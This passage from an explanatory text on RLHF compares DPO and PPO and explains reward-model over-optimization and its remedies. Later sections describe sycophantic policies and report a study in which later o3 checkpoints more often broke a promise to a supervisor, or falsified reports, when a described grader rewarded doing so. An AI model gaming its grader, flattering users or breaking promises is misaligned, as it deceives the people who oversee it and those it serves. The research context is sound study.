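The cancellation matters because Z(x) is the only quantity a program cannot calculate. It can get all the probabilities in the loss from the policy and the reference model.

The three-response example used earlier for the best policy, with β = 1 and log Z(x) = 0.77, shows the reversal at work:

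| Response | Reference probability | Best probability | Log of their ratio | After adding log Z(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.600 | 0.279 | −0.77 | 0 |
| B | 0.300 | 0.379 | 0.23 | 1 |
| C | 0.100 | 0.343 | 1.23 | 2 |

The last column recovers the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without Z(x), each reward is 0.77 too low, but the gaps between the rewards are correct, and the Bradley-Terry loss uses only the gaps. Any policy therefore implies a reward for every response, up to a constant for each prompt.

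At the start of training, the policy and the reference model are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. Training then makes the preferred response more probable relative to the rejected one. Suppose β is 0.05, as in the experiments of Swamy and colleagues, and labelers prefer one response to the other 69% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.8. The two logarithms must then differ by 0.8/0.05 = 16. For two 40-token responses, training can produce this difference by making each token of the preferred response about 22% more probable and each token of the rejected one about 18% less probable.

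According to *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024), DPO avoids training a reward model and a value network, and it avoids generating responses from the policy during training, which is usually slow. For the largest InstructGPT, those two networks were much smaller than the policy, so most of the saving would have come from not generating responses.

### When both methods should give the same policy

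Since every policy implies a reward, a developer can search for the best fit to the comparisons either among reward models or among policies. Swamy and colleagues prove that both searches end at the same policy under certain conditions, most importantly that the reward models and the policies can represent exactly the same set of rewards. Both searches must also find the true optimum, and if training uses a reference model, the network must be able to represent the ideal policy. The result doesn't depend on how many comparisons there are or which responses they cover.

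*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2025) shows what happens when a network is too limited, assuming unlimited comparisons and perfect optimization. It measures each method by the true average net reward of its policy.

| Can the reward model represent the true reward? | Can the network represent the best policy? | Which method is better? |
|---|---|---|
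| Yes | Yes | They are equal |
| Yes | No | A reward model with reinforcement learning is at least as good |
| No | Yes | DPO is at least as good |
| No | No | Either can be better |

In the second row, reinforcement learning searches for the achievable policy with the highest reward. DPO searches for the achievable policy whose implied reward best fits the comparisons, which can be a worse policy. In the third row, errors in the reward model carry over to the policy, and DPO avoids these errors.

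Shi and colleagues checked the table with GPT-2 Large, which has 774 million parameters, using an existing reward model as the source of true preferences. Reinforcement learning did better than DPO when they limited the policy by freezing the first half of its layers. DPO did better when they limited the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. DPO also did better when they limited both, probably because they had limited the reward model more severely.

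### A controlled test of the two methods

The proof by Swamy and colleagues predicts no difference when the reward model and the policy use the same network, so they tested that case. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, using the comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues had collected. The reward model and the DPO policy started from the same SFT model and learned from the same comparisons.

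They then used the reward model without PPO. The policy wrote 25 summaries of each post, the reward model ranked them, and the best and worst became a new pair for DPO. They call this *online DPO*. It uses the same loss and settings as ordinary DPO and differs only in the training pairs. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives the percentage of summaries that GPT-4o preferred to human-written ones:

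| Training | 1.4B model | 2.8B model |
|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 26.2 | 30.5 |
| DPO | 49.7 | 54.9 |
| DPO, two passes | 52.2 | not given |
| Online DPO, starting from SFT | 56.1 | 60.8 |
| Online DPO, starting from the DPO policy | 59.3 | 59.4 |

Online DPO from the SFT model took as many training steps as ordinary DPO and used no further human labels, but its win rate was about 6 points higher. For the smaller model, a second pass of DPO helped less than one round of online DPO.

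Swamy and colleagues then tested several explanations. Some researchers argue that DPO fails to keep the policy close to the reference model, because it trains only on the responses in its dataset and the probabilities of all other responses can drift. This probably matters, but earlier researchers had added an explicit KL penalty to DPO without fully closing the gap. Swamy and colleagues also tested whether extra samples make the search for a good policy easier, even if they are redundant, but the win rate barely rose when they nearly tripled the number of prompts for online DPO.

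Training on comparisons of responses from many sources might also help reward models more than policies. To test this, the researchers replaced the human comparisons with GPT-4o's choices between pairs of summaries from the SFT model alone. Another round of online DPO still improved the DPO policy.

Another explanation is that reward models generalize better to unfamiliar responses. The researchers confirmed that an ordinary reward model is better at picking the best of many new samples than the reward implied by a DPO policy. But it was also better at predicting held-out comparisons similar to the training data. Both had started from the same network and learned from the same comparisons, so this advantage also needs explaining.

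### A simple judge and a complicated writer

Swamy and colleagues favor an explanation based on a *generation-verification gap*, which means that judging a finished answer takes a simpler rule than writing a good one. In their maze example, a network can judge a route just by checking that it reaches the exit without crossing a wall, but to find a route from anywhere in the maze, it has to pick the right turn at every junction.

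This argument compares two language models, so it doesn't depend on whether people find judging easier than writing. A reward model takes in a whole summary and detects, for example, whether it mentions that this is the young man's first date. The policy that DPO trains has to build the same preference into its probabilities at every token, and each probability depends on all the ways the summary could continue. DPO doesn't train a separate reward model, so it has to learn this harder rule from the start.

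A simple reward model also narrows the search for a policy. Suppose a million policies fit the comparisons about equally well, but only a thousand of them are the best policy for some simple reward. DPO could end at any of the million, while training that first finds a simple reward model and then its best policy can end only at one of the thousand. If people's preferences follow a fairly simple rule, the smaller group is a better place to look. In the version of their paper published in 2026, Swamy and colleagues conclude that training with a reward model therefore needs less data.

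This account needs a reason why a reward model as large as the policy would learn a simple rule when it could also represent complicated ones. Swamy and colleagues rely on evidence that large networks tend to learn simple functions when those fit the data. They cite several theories of this tendency but do not measure how simple their reward models are. Their most direct evidence is that a reward model much smaller than the policy picked the best of several summaries almost as well as one the size of the policy, and a much larger one did no better.

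They also looked for tasks on which the advantage should disappear. One was to summarize a post in two words, which leaves little difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. GPT-4o supplied the training preferences and judged the results. Online DPO improved the DPO policy's win rate by at most about 1 point.

In another test, the researchers replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a version of ROUGE that takes word order into account. Judging a summary then requires the reference summary, and a model that had the reference could reproduce it. Online DPO brought no improvement, but an extra pass of ordinary DPO raised the score slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit.

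Both results fit the explanation, but other explanations are possible. Two-word summaries leave less room for improvement of any kind. With ROUGE-L, the reward model is not given the reference summary, so it may have been too inaccurate to help.

Another prediction is that the advantage should disappear with unlimited comparisons, because DPO would then have enough data to learn the harder rule. Swamy and colleagues trained on smaller and smaller shares of their data, and online DPO stayed about 10 to 12 points ahead at every size (a larger lead than in the table above). They suggest that even the full dataset is far too small for the gap to start closing. That may be right, but even then the experiment doesn't support the prediction.

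Shi and colleagues support the explanation with a mathematical example in which the reward depends on only k of a response's d features and the policy writes two tokens. The reward model's error can shrink in proportion to k log d / n, where n is the number of comparisons, while DPO's error shrinks no faster than d/n. With 10 relevant features out of 1,000, k log d is about 69, so DPO would need roughly 14 times as many comparisons for the same error, ignoring constant factors. This is because a policy's implied reward mixes the true reward with the reference model's behavior, so it depends on many features even when the true reward depends on few.

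This rate requires a method that is impractical to compute, and the guarantee for a practical method is weaker. But when Shi and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons, the reward model predicted preferences better than DPO's implied reward as the data became scarce.

### PPO against DPO

In 2024, when many open models used DPO, Ivison and colleagues compared it with PPO and measured the effects of three other choices. They started from Tülu 2, a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had been through supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It averaged 56.8 on eleven tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, truthfulness, safety and instruction following.

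| What changed | Average score before and after |
|---|---|
| Comparisons for DPO, from the worst of 14 datasets to the best | 51.5, 61.0 |
| DPO to PPO, with the best dataset | 61.0, 62.2 |
| Reward model for PPO, from 13B to 70B | 62.2, 62.8 |
| Prompts for PPO, with more mathematics and code | 62.8, 62.4 |

The choice of comparisons mattered far more than the algorithm. Training on the worst dataset, from Chatbot Arena, lowered the model's overall score, mainly because its safety score fell from 91.8 to 58.1. The best dataset was UltraFeedback, which consists of model-written responses with separate ratings for several qualities.

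Across five datasets, PPO beat DPO by an average of 0.7 points. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. PPO models were much more likely to work through mathematics problems step by step, which may explain part of the gain in reasoning.

The larger reward model picked much better responses from groups of 16, but almost all its benefit to the PPO policy was in school mathematics, where accuracy rose from 53% to 58%. Accuracy reached 62% when PPO also used prompts from the mathematics test's training set. DPO cannot use such prompts until someone has compared responses to them, so this is an advantage of having a reward model. However, a broader mix of prompts did not improve the overall average.

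PPO does not always win. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, trained four models to summarize Reddit posts, with a larger reward model in place of human judges. The table gives win rates against the reference summaries:

| Model | DPO | PPO (GRPO for the largest) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 43.7 | 62.9 |
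| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 76.1 | 80.5 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 64.8 | 47.3 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 70.3 | 64.9 |

Only the first row is an average of several runs, so the other results may partly reflect luck. When Ackermann and colleagues reduced the number of comparisons, DPO did better than PPO, although one would expect the reverse if reward models need less data. This is probably because PPO moves the policy toward responses the reward model cannot score accurately. Retraining the reward model partway through, on the same comparisons with new weights, produced a better policy than DPO did for all four models.

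### The reward model, fresh samples and the algorithm

Replacing DPO with PPO adds a separate reward model, fresh samples from the current policy, and a reinforcement learning algorithm. Developers can choose these separately. For example, online DPO can use a reward model and fresh samples without PPO. It can also work without a reward model if a person or an AI judge compares the new responses, as AI judges did in experiments by Oh and colleagues.

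Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, isolated the effect of fresh samples. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on users' requests to ChatGPT, using an existing reward model to score responses, and separately on mathematics problems, using a program to check the answers. Within each task, they kept the source of reward the same and varied how often they updated the copy of the policy that wrote the responses.

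| Training | Chat: AlpacaEval win rate | Chat: Arena-Hard score | Mathematics: MATH-500 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 27.3 | 27.8 | 47.4 |
| DPO, responses from the starting model only | 53.2 | 38.2 | 53.7 |
| DPO, writer updated every 10 steps | 81.6 | 43.0 | 57.2 |
| DPO, writer updated every step | 83.1 | 50.4 | 58.7 |
| GRPO, writer updated every step | 75.2 | 54.3 | 58.1 |

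GPT-4 judged the responses on AlpacaEval, which corrects for length, and GPT-4o judged those on Arena-Hard. Online DPO, which uses fresh samples at every step, scored 30 points higher on AlpacaEval, 12 higher on Arena-Hard and 5 higher in mathematics than DPO trained only on responses from the starting model. GRPO scored 8 points lower than online DPO on AlpacaEval, 4 points higher on Arena-Hard and almost the same in mathematics. Combining the two losses made no substantial difference in mathematics.

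Swamy and colleagues call their setup "online", but Lanchantin and colleagues would call it "offline", because the starting policy wrote one batch of summaries that was never refreshed. Swamy and colleagues gained about 6 points by replacing the original human comparisons with pairs of these summaries, ranked by a reward model. The much larger gain on AlpacaEval came from continuing to refresh the responses. The two gains come from different models and tests, so their sizes are not directly comparable, but both support training on the policy's own recent responses.

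Swamy and colleagues had doubted that fresh samples are valuable in themselves, because the reward model that labels them has learned nothing new. The chat results of Lanchantin and colleagues make that doubt hard to maintain. A reward model can have learned a preference that the policy has not yet picked up. To pass it on, training needs pairs of responses that differ in the relevant way and that the policy might actually write. As the policy improves, old pairs increasingly show it mistakes it no longer makes. (In mathematics the no-new-information argument doesn't apply, because the program checks every new answer against the correct one.)

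The value of a separate reward model is harder to isolate, but there is some evidence from the test in which GPT-4o compared pairs of the SFT model's own summaries. Ordinary DPO on those choices did about as well as online DPO from the same SFT model, so adding a reward model didn't help. It helped only in the next round, when the reward model ranked new summaries written by the DPO policy. A reward model is therefore useful mainly because it can label new samples without the expense of further judgments.

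A DPO policy's implied reward can partly replace a separate reward model. Swamy and colleagues had a DPO policy write several summaries and used its implied reward to choose among them, which improved the win rate, but a separate reward model ranked the summaries significantly better.

Of the three changes, the evidence most strongly favors fresh samples. A separate reward model is a good way to label them, but it is replaceable. The evidence gives little reason to prefer a particular reinforcement learning algorithm. Lanchantin and colleagues tested one 8-billion-parameter model and used GRPO, so their results don't show whether PPO's value network would help. Shi and colleagues found one situation in which the algorithm does matter. When they increased the scale of the rewards from 0.4 to 4, reinforcement learning gained a clear advantage over online DPO, as their theory predicted.

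The samples do not have to come from the latest version of the policy. In mathematics, updating the model that generates the responses only every 100 steps gave an accuracy of 58.9%, as good as updating it at every step. In chat, updating every 100 steps made training unstable, but updating every 5 or 10 steps worked about as well on AlpacaEval as updating at every step. Between updates, many computers can generate responses in parallel without waiting for the latest policy, which recovers part of the efficiency that made DPO attractive.

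## When the score stops tracking human preference

PPO searches for responses that the reward model scores highly, but some of those scores are mistakenly high. As training continues, these mistakes account for a growing share of the gain in score. Eventually the score keeps rising while people like the responses less. This is called over-optimization, and it limits how much training a given set of human comparisons can support.

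### How a search finds mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores responses sensibly, except that it gives one in a thousand a very high score for no good reason. Only about one in 500 ordinary comparisons would include such a response, so the model would do almost as well on a test set as a model without the fault. But a best-of-1,000 search has a 63% chance of sampling at least one of these responses, and will then pick one. PPO comes to favor them more gradually. Each time the policy writes one, that response gets a large advantage and becomes more probable.

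Random errors of ordinary size do less harm. Suppose a score is the response's true quality plus independent noise, and that both follow normal distributions with the same variance. Responses that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point better than average, because noise accounts for half of their lead. Selecting harder for high scores still improves quality, but only half as fast as it raises the scores. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use this case to show that such noise cannot make quality fall. Quality can fall only if the errors are worse among high-scoring responses than among ordinary ones.

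Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early version of their reward model, using KL penalties of different strengths, and had labelers compare each policy's summaries with the Reddit posters' own. Light training improved the summaries. With heavier training, labelers preferred them less often, although the reward model predicted that this preference would keep rising. Eventually, the model's scores became anti-correlated with human preferences.

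One heavily trained policy had a KL divergence of 250 nats from the SFT model, compared with 14 for the finished 6.7-billion-parameter policy. The task called for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens, so 250 nats means that a typical token was more than 180 times as probable under the policy as under the SFT model. Labelers must have compared very little text like this policy's summaries.

When the researchers used best-of-N to pick summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked earlier and at a much lower level than with any of their reward models.

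### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this curve precisely would take a very large number of human judgments, so Gao and colleagues replaced the people with a model. They used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" model and treated its scores as the truth. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-N or PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold model's score.

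One test prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which response a small proxy reward model picked as the number of samples grew.

| Samples | Response picked | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
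| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The search found the right answer within ten samples but later replaced it with "tornado". The gold model also scored "pothole" slightly above "sponge", so it is an imperfect substitute for human judges. Single questions give erratic results like these, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves.

The curves are simplest in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the initial one. For small changes to a policy, the KL divergence grows with the square of the change, so d is roughly proportional to the distance moved. The gain in gold score is

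best-of-N: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

where α and β are constants fitted to each setup. α sets how fast the score climbs at first, and β sets how strongly over-optimization pulls it back.

For best-of-N with illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.2, the slope of the curve, α − 2βd, reaches zero at d = α/(2β) = 2.5. The KL divergence there is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to an N of about 1,400. The gain at the peak is α²/(4β) = 1.25.

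| N | KL | d | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1.2 | 1.10 | 0.86 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 1.78 | 1.15 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

On this curve, the best of 60,000 responses is no better than the best of 78. Most of the gain also comes early, so stopping well before the peak loses little of it.

For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and its height is βd. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at 1.8 when d = 4.5, a KL divergence of 20 nats. By 148 nats, the gain is back to zero. In the experiments, too, PPO moved much farther from the initial policy than best-of-N before peaking, and its peak was higher. Gao and colleagues therefore warn against using KL divergence to compare how hard different methods have optimized.

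"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives a best-of-N formula that was chosen from data up to N = 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to N = 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less secure, because its slope is infinite at d = 0 and it must therefore be wrong for very small changes to the policy.

The setup may also underestimate the proxies' errors. The gold model and the proxies are all GPT-3-style networks, so they probably make some of the same mistakes. Comparing a proxy with the gold model wouldn't reveal those mistakes, though a person might catch them.

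### Larger reward models and more comparisons

Larger reward models delay the decline. In the PPO experiments, α stayed nearly constant as the reward model grew, while β fell smoothly. Even a modest fall in β has a large effect because β appears in an exponent. In the example above, lowering β from 0.40 to 0.35 moves the peak from 20 nats to 41 and increases its height by a quarter.

More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training for four passes over 2,000 comparisons worked no better than training for one, while a single pass over 8,000 worked much better.

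Gao and colleagues found no sign that a larger policy is better at exploiting a reward model's faults. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a higher level, but the two peaked at nearly the same KL divergence and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. They tested only these two sizes, both far smaller than today's leading models.

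They could not find a clean rule for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. In their simplified model, the true qualities of responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. No method can then gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The best of n draws from a normal distribution lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the mean, and M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, which is where the logarithm comes from. The formula also suggests how far to optimize, since moving the policy beyond a K of about log(pM) cannot raise the limit.

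The model is crude because real reward models learn about one response from judgments of others, so the experiment is better evidence. A 70-billion-parameter reward model served as the gold model and labeled between 600 and 300,000 pairs. Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on those labels and recorded the highest gold score each reached. The peak gain rose in line with √(log M). Linear and square-root functions of M fit far worse, and the pattern held when the researchers added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

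If this holds, the returns on labels shrink very quickly. To repeat the improvement from going from 600 comparisons to 300,000, a developer would need about 1.2 billion. But that number depends heavily on the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted about as well as its square root, and log M implies 150 million. The larger datasets also covered more prompts, so the results don't separate the effect of more labels from that of more varied prompts. The study also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed model and did not train a policy.

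All the comparisons in that study were between responses from the same fixed model, so the law covers collecting more labels of that kind but not collecting comparisons as the policy changes.

Over-optimization also occurs in methods that leave out the reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula describing over-optimization in reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not fix the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

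### Moving away from the data

The most important errors come from *distribution shift*, when the responses the reward model scores stop resembling those it learned from. Gao and colleagues give the example of length. If the longer response was better in every pair that people compared, a reward model could learn that longer is always better, and PPO would keep lengthening responses after the extra length stopped helping.

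Ackermann and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons would not necessarily fix this if they all used responses from the SFT model. A reward model that cannot represent people's preferences exactly has to approximate them, and training finds the approximation that works best on the SFT model's responses. After the first update, the policy produces a different mix of responses, for which another approximation would usually be better.

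The clearest demonstration is an older experiment by Christiano and colleagues. They normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in this test they collected all of them at the start, with a program that knew the true reward making the choices. On Pong, this sometimes produced a player that learned to avoid losing points but not to score them. It kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence.

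The program labeled the clips correctly, but the early clips showed a beginner's play. A Pong player that moves at random loses nearly every point, so these clips contained many lost points and few won ones. The reward model probably learned from them that losing a point is bad, but little about winning one. Once the player stopped losing points, it needed a reward for winning them, and the early clips had included few examples of that.

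### Stopping early

The KL penalty is the standard defense, but Gao and colleagues found that, for a given distance from the initial policy, it raised the proxy score without raising the gold score. The penalty made the policy settle closer to the initial policy, so it affected the gold score much as stopping the run early would. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

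Stopping early is useful, and Ouyang and colleagues got poor results when they removed the KL penalty altogether. But developers can't tell where to stop from the reward model's score, because it keeps rising after human preference has peaked. The KL divergence is only a rough guide, because changes to wording that nobody cares about can make it large, while a small, targeted change can greatly alter the policy's behavior. To find the peak, developers have to ask people to judge responses from several points in the run, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

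### Combining several reward models

Separately trained reward models tend to give similar scores to familiar responses and different scores to strange ones, so a wide spread can serve as a warning. Suppose three reward models score one response 2.0, 1.8 and 1.9, and another 4.1, 0.5 and 2.0. The second has the higher average, but only because one model gave it 4.1. A cautious developer could use the lowest score, which favors the first response by 1.8 to 0.5, or subtract from the average a penalty that grows with the variance. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) introduced both rules for RLHF. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) says experiments have shown that cautious scoring can substantially reduce over-optimization, particularly when the labels are noisy.

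An ensemble of reward models cannot catch an error that all its members make. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found several faults that policies could exploit even with an ensemble, because all its members made similar errors. Ensembles worked better when their members were pretrained separately than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Separate pretraining is expensive, though, and did not eliminate the problem. The members still learn from comparisons of the same responses, so they may all extend the same misleading pattern to new ones.

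### Reusing old comparisons

Another approach is to retrain the reward model during the run, giving more weight to the old comparisons that are most relevant to the current policy. Ackermann and colleagues call this off-policy correction. If the policy is three times as likely as the SFT model to write the preferred response in a pair, and twice as likely to write the rejected one, the pair gets a weight of 3 × 2 = 6. With enough data, training on the weighted comparisons approximates training on comparisons of the policy's own responses.

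The researchers retrained the reward model after every 100,000 episodes and reset the KL penalty's reference to the policy at that point. After three such stages on summarization, their policies had win rates 9 to 28 percentage points higher than ordinary PPO or GRPO, depending on the model. When GPT-4.1 nano, instead of a larger reward model, supplied the labels and judged the results, the full method had a win rate of 70.4%, compared with 57.0% for PPO.

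The weights probably don't explain most of the improvement. Such weights vary enormously, and a few pairs can dominate the training, so the researchers raised them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of a million into 1.014. In a test with one run per version, PPO had a win rate of 59.6%. Moving the KL penalty's reference, without retraining the reward model, raised it to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain therefore came from letting the policy move farther in stages.

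The method needs no new labels or samples, so it may well be worth using. But if no pair in the old data shows a particular fault, no choice of weights can teach the reward model to penalize it.

### Comparing the current responses

The most direct remedy is to have labelers compare the policy's current answers, retrain the reward model on their choices, and then continue training the policy. If the policy has learned to pad its answers, the new pairs will include padded answers, and labelers can reject them.

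Gao and colleagues recommend this and use their formula to estimate its value. If a policy covers a distance d in k rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gain in gold score is β × d × log k larger than if it covers d in one round. In the example with α = 1 and β = 0.4, one round to the peak gains 1.8, and two rounds covering the same total distance gain 3.0. The estimate assumes that α and β stay constant across rounds and that the distances add up. It also implies that more and shorter rounds could increase the gain without limit, which cannot be right, because part of the formula fails for small changes.

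In the gold-model simulation in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025), over-optimization decreased over successive rounds as the reward models came closer to the gold model. However, the improvement began to level off after three rounds, and over-optimization never disappeared. Starting each round from the original policy was the most reliable option, though it gave the policy less room to improve.

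Real labelers also tend to disagree more as the policy's responses become more alike. Even so, fresh comparisons are the only one of these remedies that adds missing information about people's preferences. The others slow the policy's changes or make better use of the judgments people have already given. Because a successful training run moves the policy away from the responses people judged, developers have to plan to keep collecting human judgments, both to retrain the reward model and to check whether a higher score still means a better response.

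### When the judges are wrong

In the cases so far, the labels were right but the reward model learned the wrong thing from them. Gao and colleagues distinguish this from a second kind of over-optimization, in which the labels themselves differ from what people want. Their experiments cannot measure this second kind, because the gold model is correct by definition. They mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it was grasping a ball. The people watching approved, so a reward model that predicted their choices perfectly would have rewarded the behavior too.

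Flattery is a likely example in language models. People tend to favor responses that agree with them, so a policy trained on their choices can become *sycophantic*, telling users what they want to hear. Suppose labelers prefer an agreeable but mistaken answer to an accurate one 60% of the time. The best-fitting reward model then scores the mistaken answer higher by log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41. More labels from the same people would make the estimate of this gap more precise but wouldn't remove it.

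Training can then turn a mild bias into a strong one. If the reference model is equally likely to write either answer, the optimal policy at InstructGPT's KL coefficient of 0.02 is e^(0.41/0.02), or more than 600 million, times as likely to write the mistaken, flattering answer as the other one. Real training stops far short of that but pushes in the same direction, so the policy may end up giving the flattering answer nearly every time, even though only six labelers in ten preferred it.

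The remedies for a faulty reward model do little when the labelers themselves prefer flattery. New comparisons from the same labelers repeat the bias, and every reward model in an ensemble learns it. Having those labelers test the finished policy doesn't help either, since they will like its flattery too. The developer has to change how people judge. For instance, labelers could check claims against a source, or judge answers to someone else's question, where they have no opinion of their own to defend. Persuasive answers that hurried judges accept pose the same problem.

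Errors in the reward model and errors in the human labels require different tests. If the reward model's score rises but the usual labelers like the responses less, the error is in the reward model. Finding errors in the labels requires better-informed judges, who may not like responses that the usual labelers do.

### Policies that aim at the grader

PPO reinforces whatever earns a high reward, so a policy can over-optimize by drifting into padding or flattery even if it has no representation of the reward model. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward deliberately, and warned that their scaling laws might not hold for models that could.

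In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested whether newer models act on what they believe the grader will reward. They studied four checkpoints, or saved copies, from a training run of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. A model that serves its users and one that aims to please its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers needed cases where the grader rewards something else.

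They did this by training copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards single quotation marks in code and OpenAI leaders who want double ones. For another copy, the preferences were swapped. If both copies wrote code the way the grader supposedly preferred, the checkpoint favored the grader over OpenAI's leaders. The researchers used three such coding-style choices and four authorities: the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership, and fictional EU laws.

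Later checkpoints on average sided with the grader more than earlier ones did across 14 sets of coding tasks, no matter which authority opposed it. The results changed much less across checkpoints when two other authorities conflicted, so the increase is less likely to be explained just by later checkpoints absorbing documents better. The trend was strong on two of the four main task sets and mixed on the other two.

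The researchers then replaced coding style with honesty. A checkpoint had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, and then got a task it could complete only with that tool. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Documents describe a grader that rewards | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Completing the task | 40% | 87% |
| Honesty | 24% | 9% |

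The late checkpoint was more honest than the early one when honesty appeared to earn the reward, and much less honest when it did not. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The run differed from classic RLHF, which rewards predicted human preferences. It aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Højmark and colleagues suspect that the cause is reinforcement learning on outcomes, such as whether code passes its tests. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. They suggest that a chat model trained with RLHF might be more sensitive to what earns a reward in conversation than in code, but they did not test one.

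If RLHF produces this tendency, new comparisons may not reveal it. Labelers see only the responses, so they can't distinguish a policy that gives them what they reward from one that gives them what they want until the two policies respond differently.

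## Replacing human judges with AI judges, rubrics and automatic checks

Collecting new human judgments for each round of training is expensive, and Lambert reports that many new teams avoid it by using AI feedback or ready-made reward models. How much of the latest models' preference data comes from people, and how much from AI, is not public. The substitutes take over different parts of the labelers' work:

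| Substitute | What it takes over | What people still supply |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge | choosing between two responses | principles, and judgments to check the judge against |
| Mixed labeling | most of the choices | verified labels, especially for hard cases |
| Rubric applied by a model | reading and scoring each response | criteria, or a good answer to derive them from |
| Automatic check | all of the scoring | problems with known answers or tests |

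### Labels from written principles

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic introduced AI feedback for harmlessness in *Constitutional AI*. They wrote a list of about ten principles, which they called a constitution, and had a language model apply them in two phases.

In the first phase, a model that was helpful but not yet harmless answered prompts designed to provoke bad behavior. When a prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbor's wifi, the model's answer named an app. The researchers then prompted the model to critique its answer according to a principle, and the critique said that the hacking would invade the neighbor's privacy. When they prompted it to rewrite the answer, the new version advised against the hacking. They repeated the critique and rewrite with randomly chosen principles and fine-tuned a pretrained model on the final versions.

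In the second phase, the fine-tuned model wrote two responses to each harmful prompt. A program turned the pair into a multiple-choice question about which response was better according to a principle, and a language model's answer became the label. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and on human comparisons for helpfulness. They then ran reinforcement learning as in ordinary RLHF.

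Ten sentences are enough to guide the AI judge for the same reason that a reward model needs few comparisons. The judge learned in pretraining what an invasion of privacy is, so the principle is needed only to make it count against a response.

Principles are also easy to change. In the team's earlier work, crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful requests, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. To fix this with human labels, the team would have had to write new instructions and collect new comparisons. With AI feedback, they could edit a principle and rerun the labeling.

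Crowdworkers preferred the new assistant to one trained on the older human labels for harmlessness. But they were instructed to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless responses, while the older labels had rewarded evasion. Their preference is therefore better evidence that changing the goal helped than that the AI recognizes harm better than people do. On a separate test of 438 comparisons, AI judges that reasoned step by step performed nearly as well as reward models trained on several hundred thousand human labels.

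### What the same money buys

AI labels cost far less than human ones, so a fair comparison has to give both the same budget rather than the same number of labels. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, made this comparison for helpfulness and summarizing Reddit posts. They priced a human-labeled pair at $1.30, based on what an earlier project had paid crowdworkers. An AI-labeled pair cost 1 cent for helpfulness and 2 cents for summarization, including the cost of generating the text. Nearly all of that cost came from judging, because the AI judge gave 32 verdicts on each pair and the majority decided the label.

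| Budget | Human pairs | AI pairs, helpfulness | AI pairs, summarization |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 76 | 9,800 | 5,200 |
| $400 | 307 | 39,000 | 21,000 |
| $1,000 | 769 | 98,000 | 52,000 |
| $13,000 | 10,000 | not tested | not tested |

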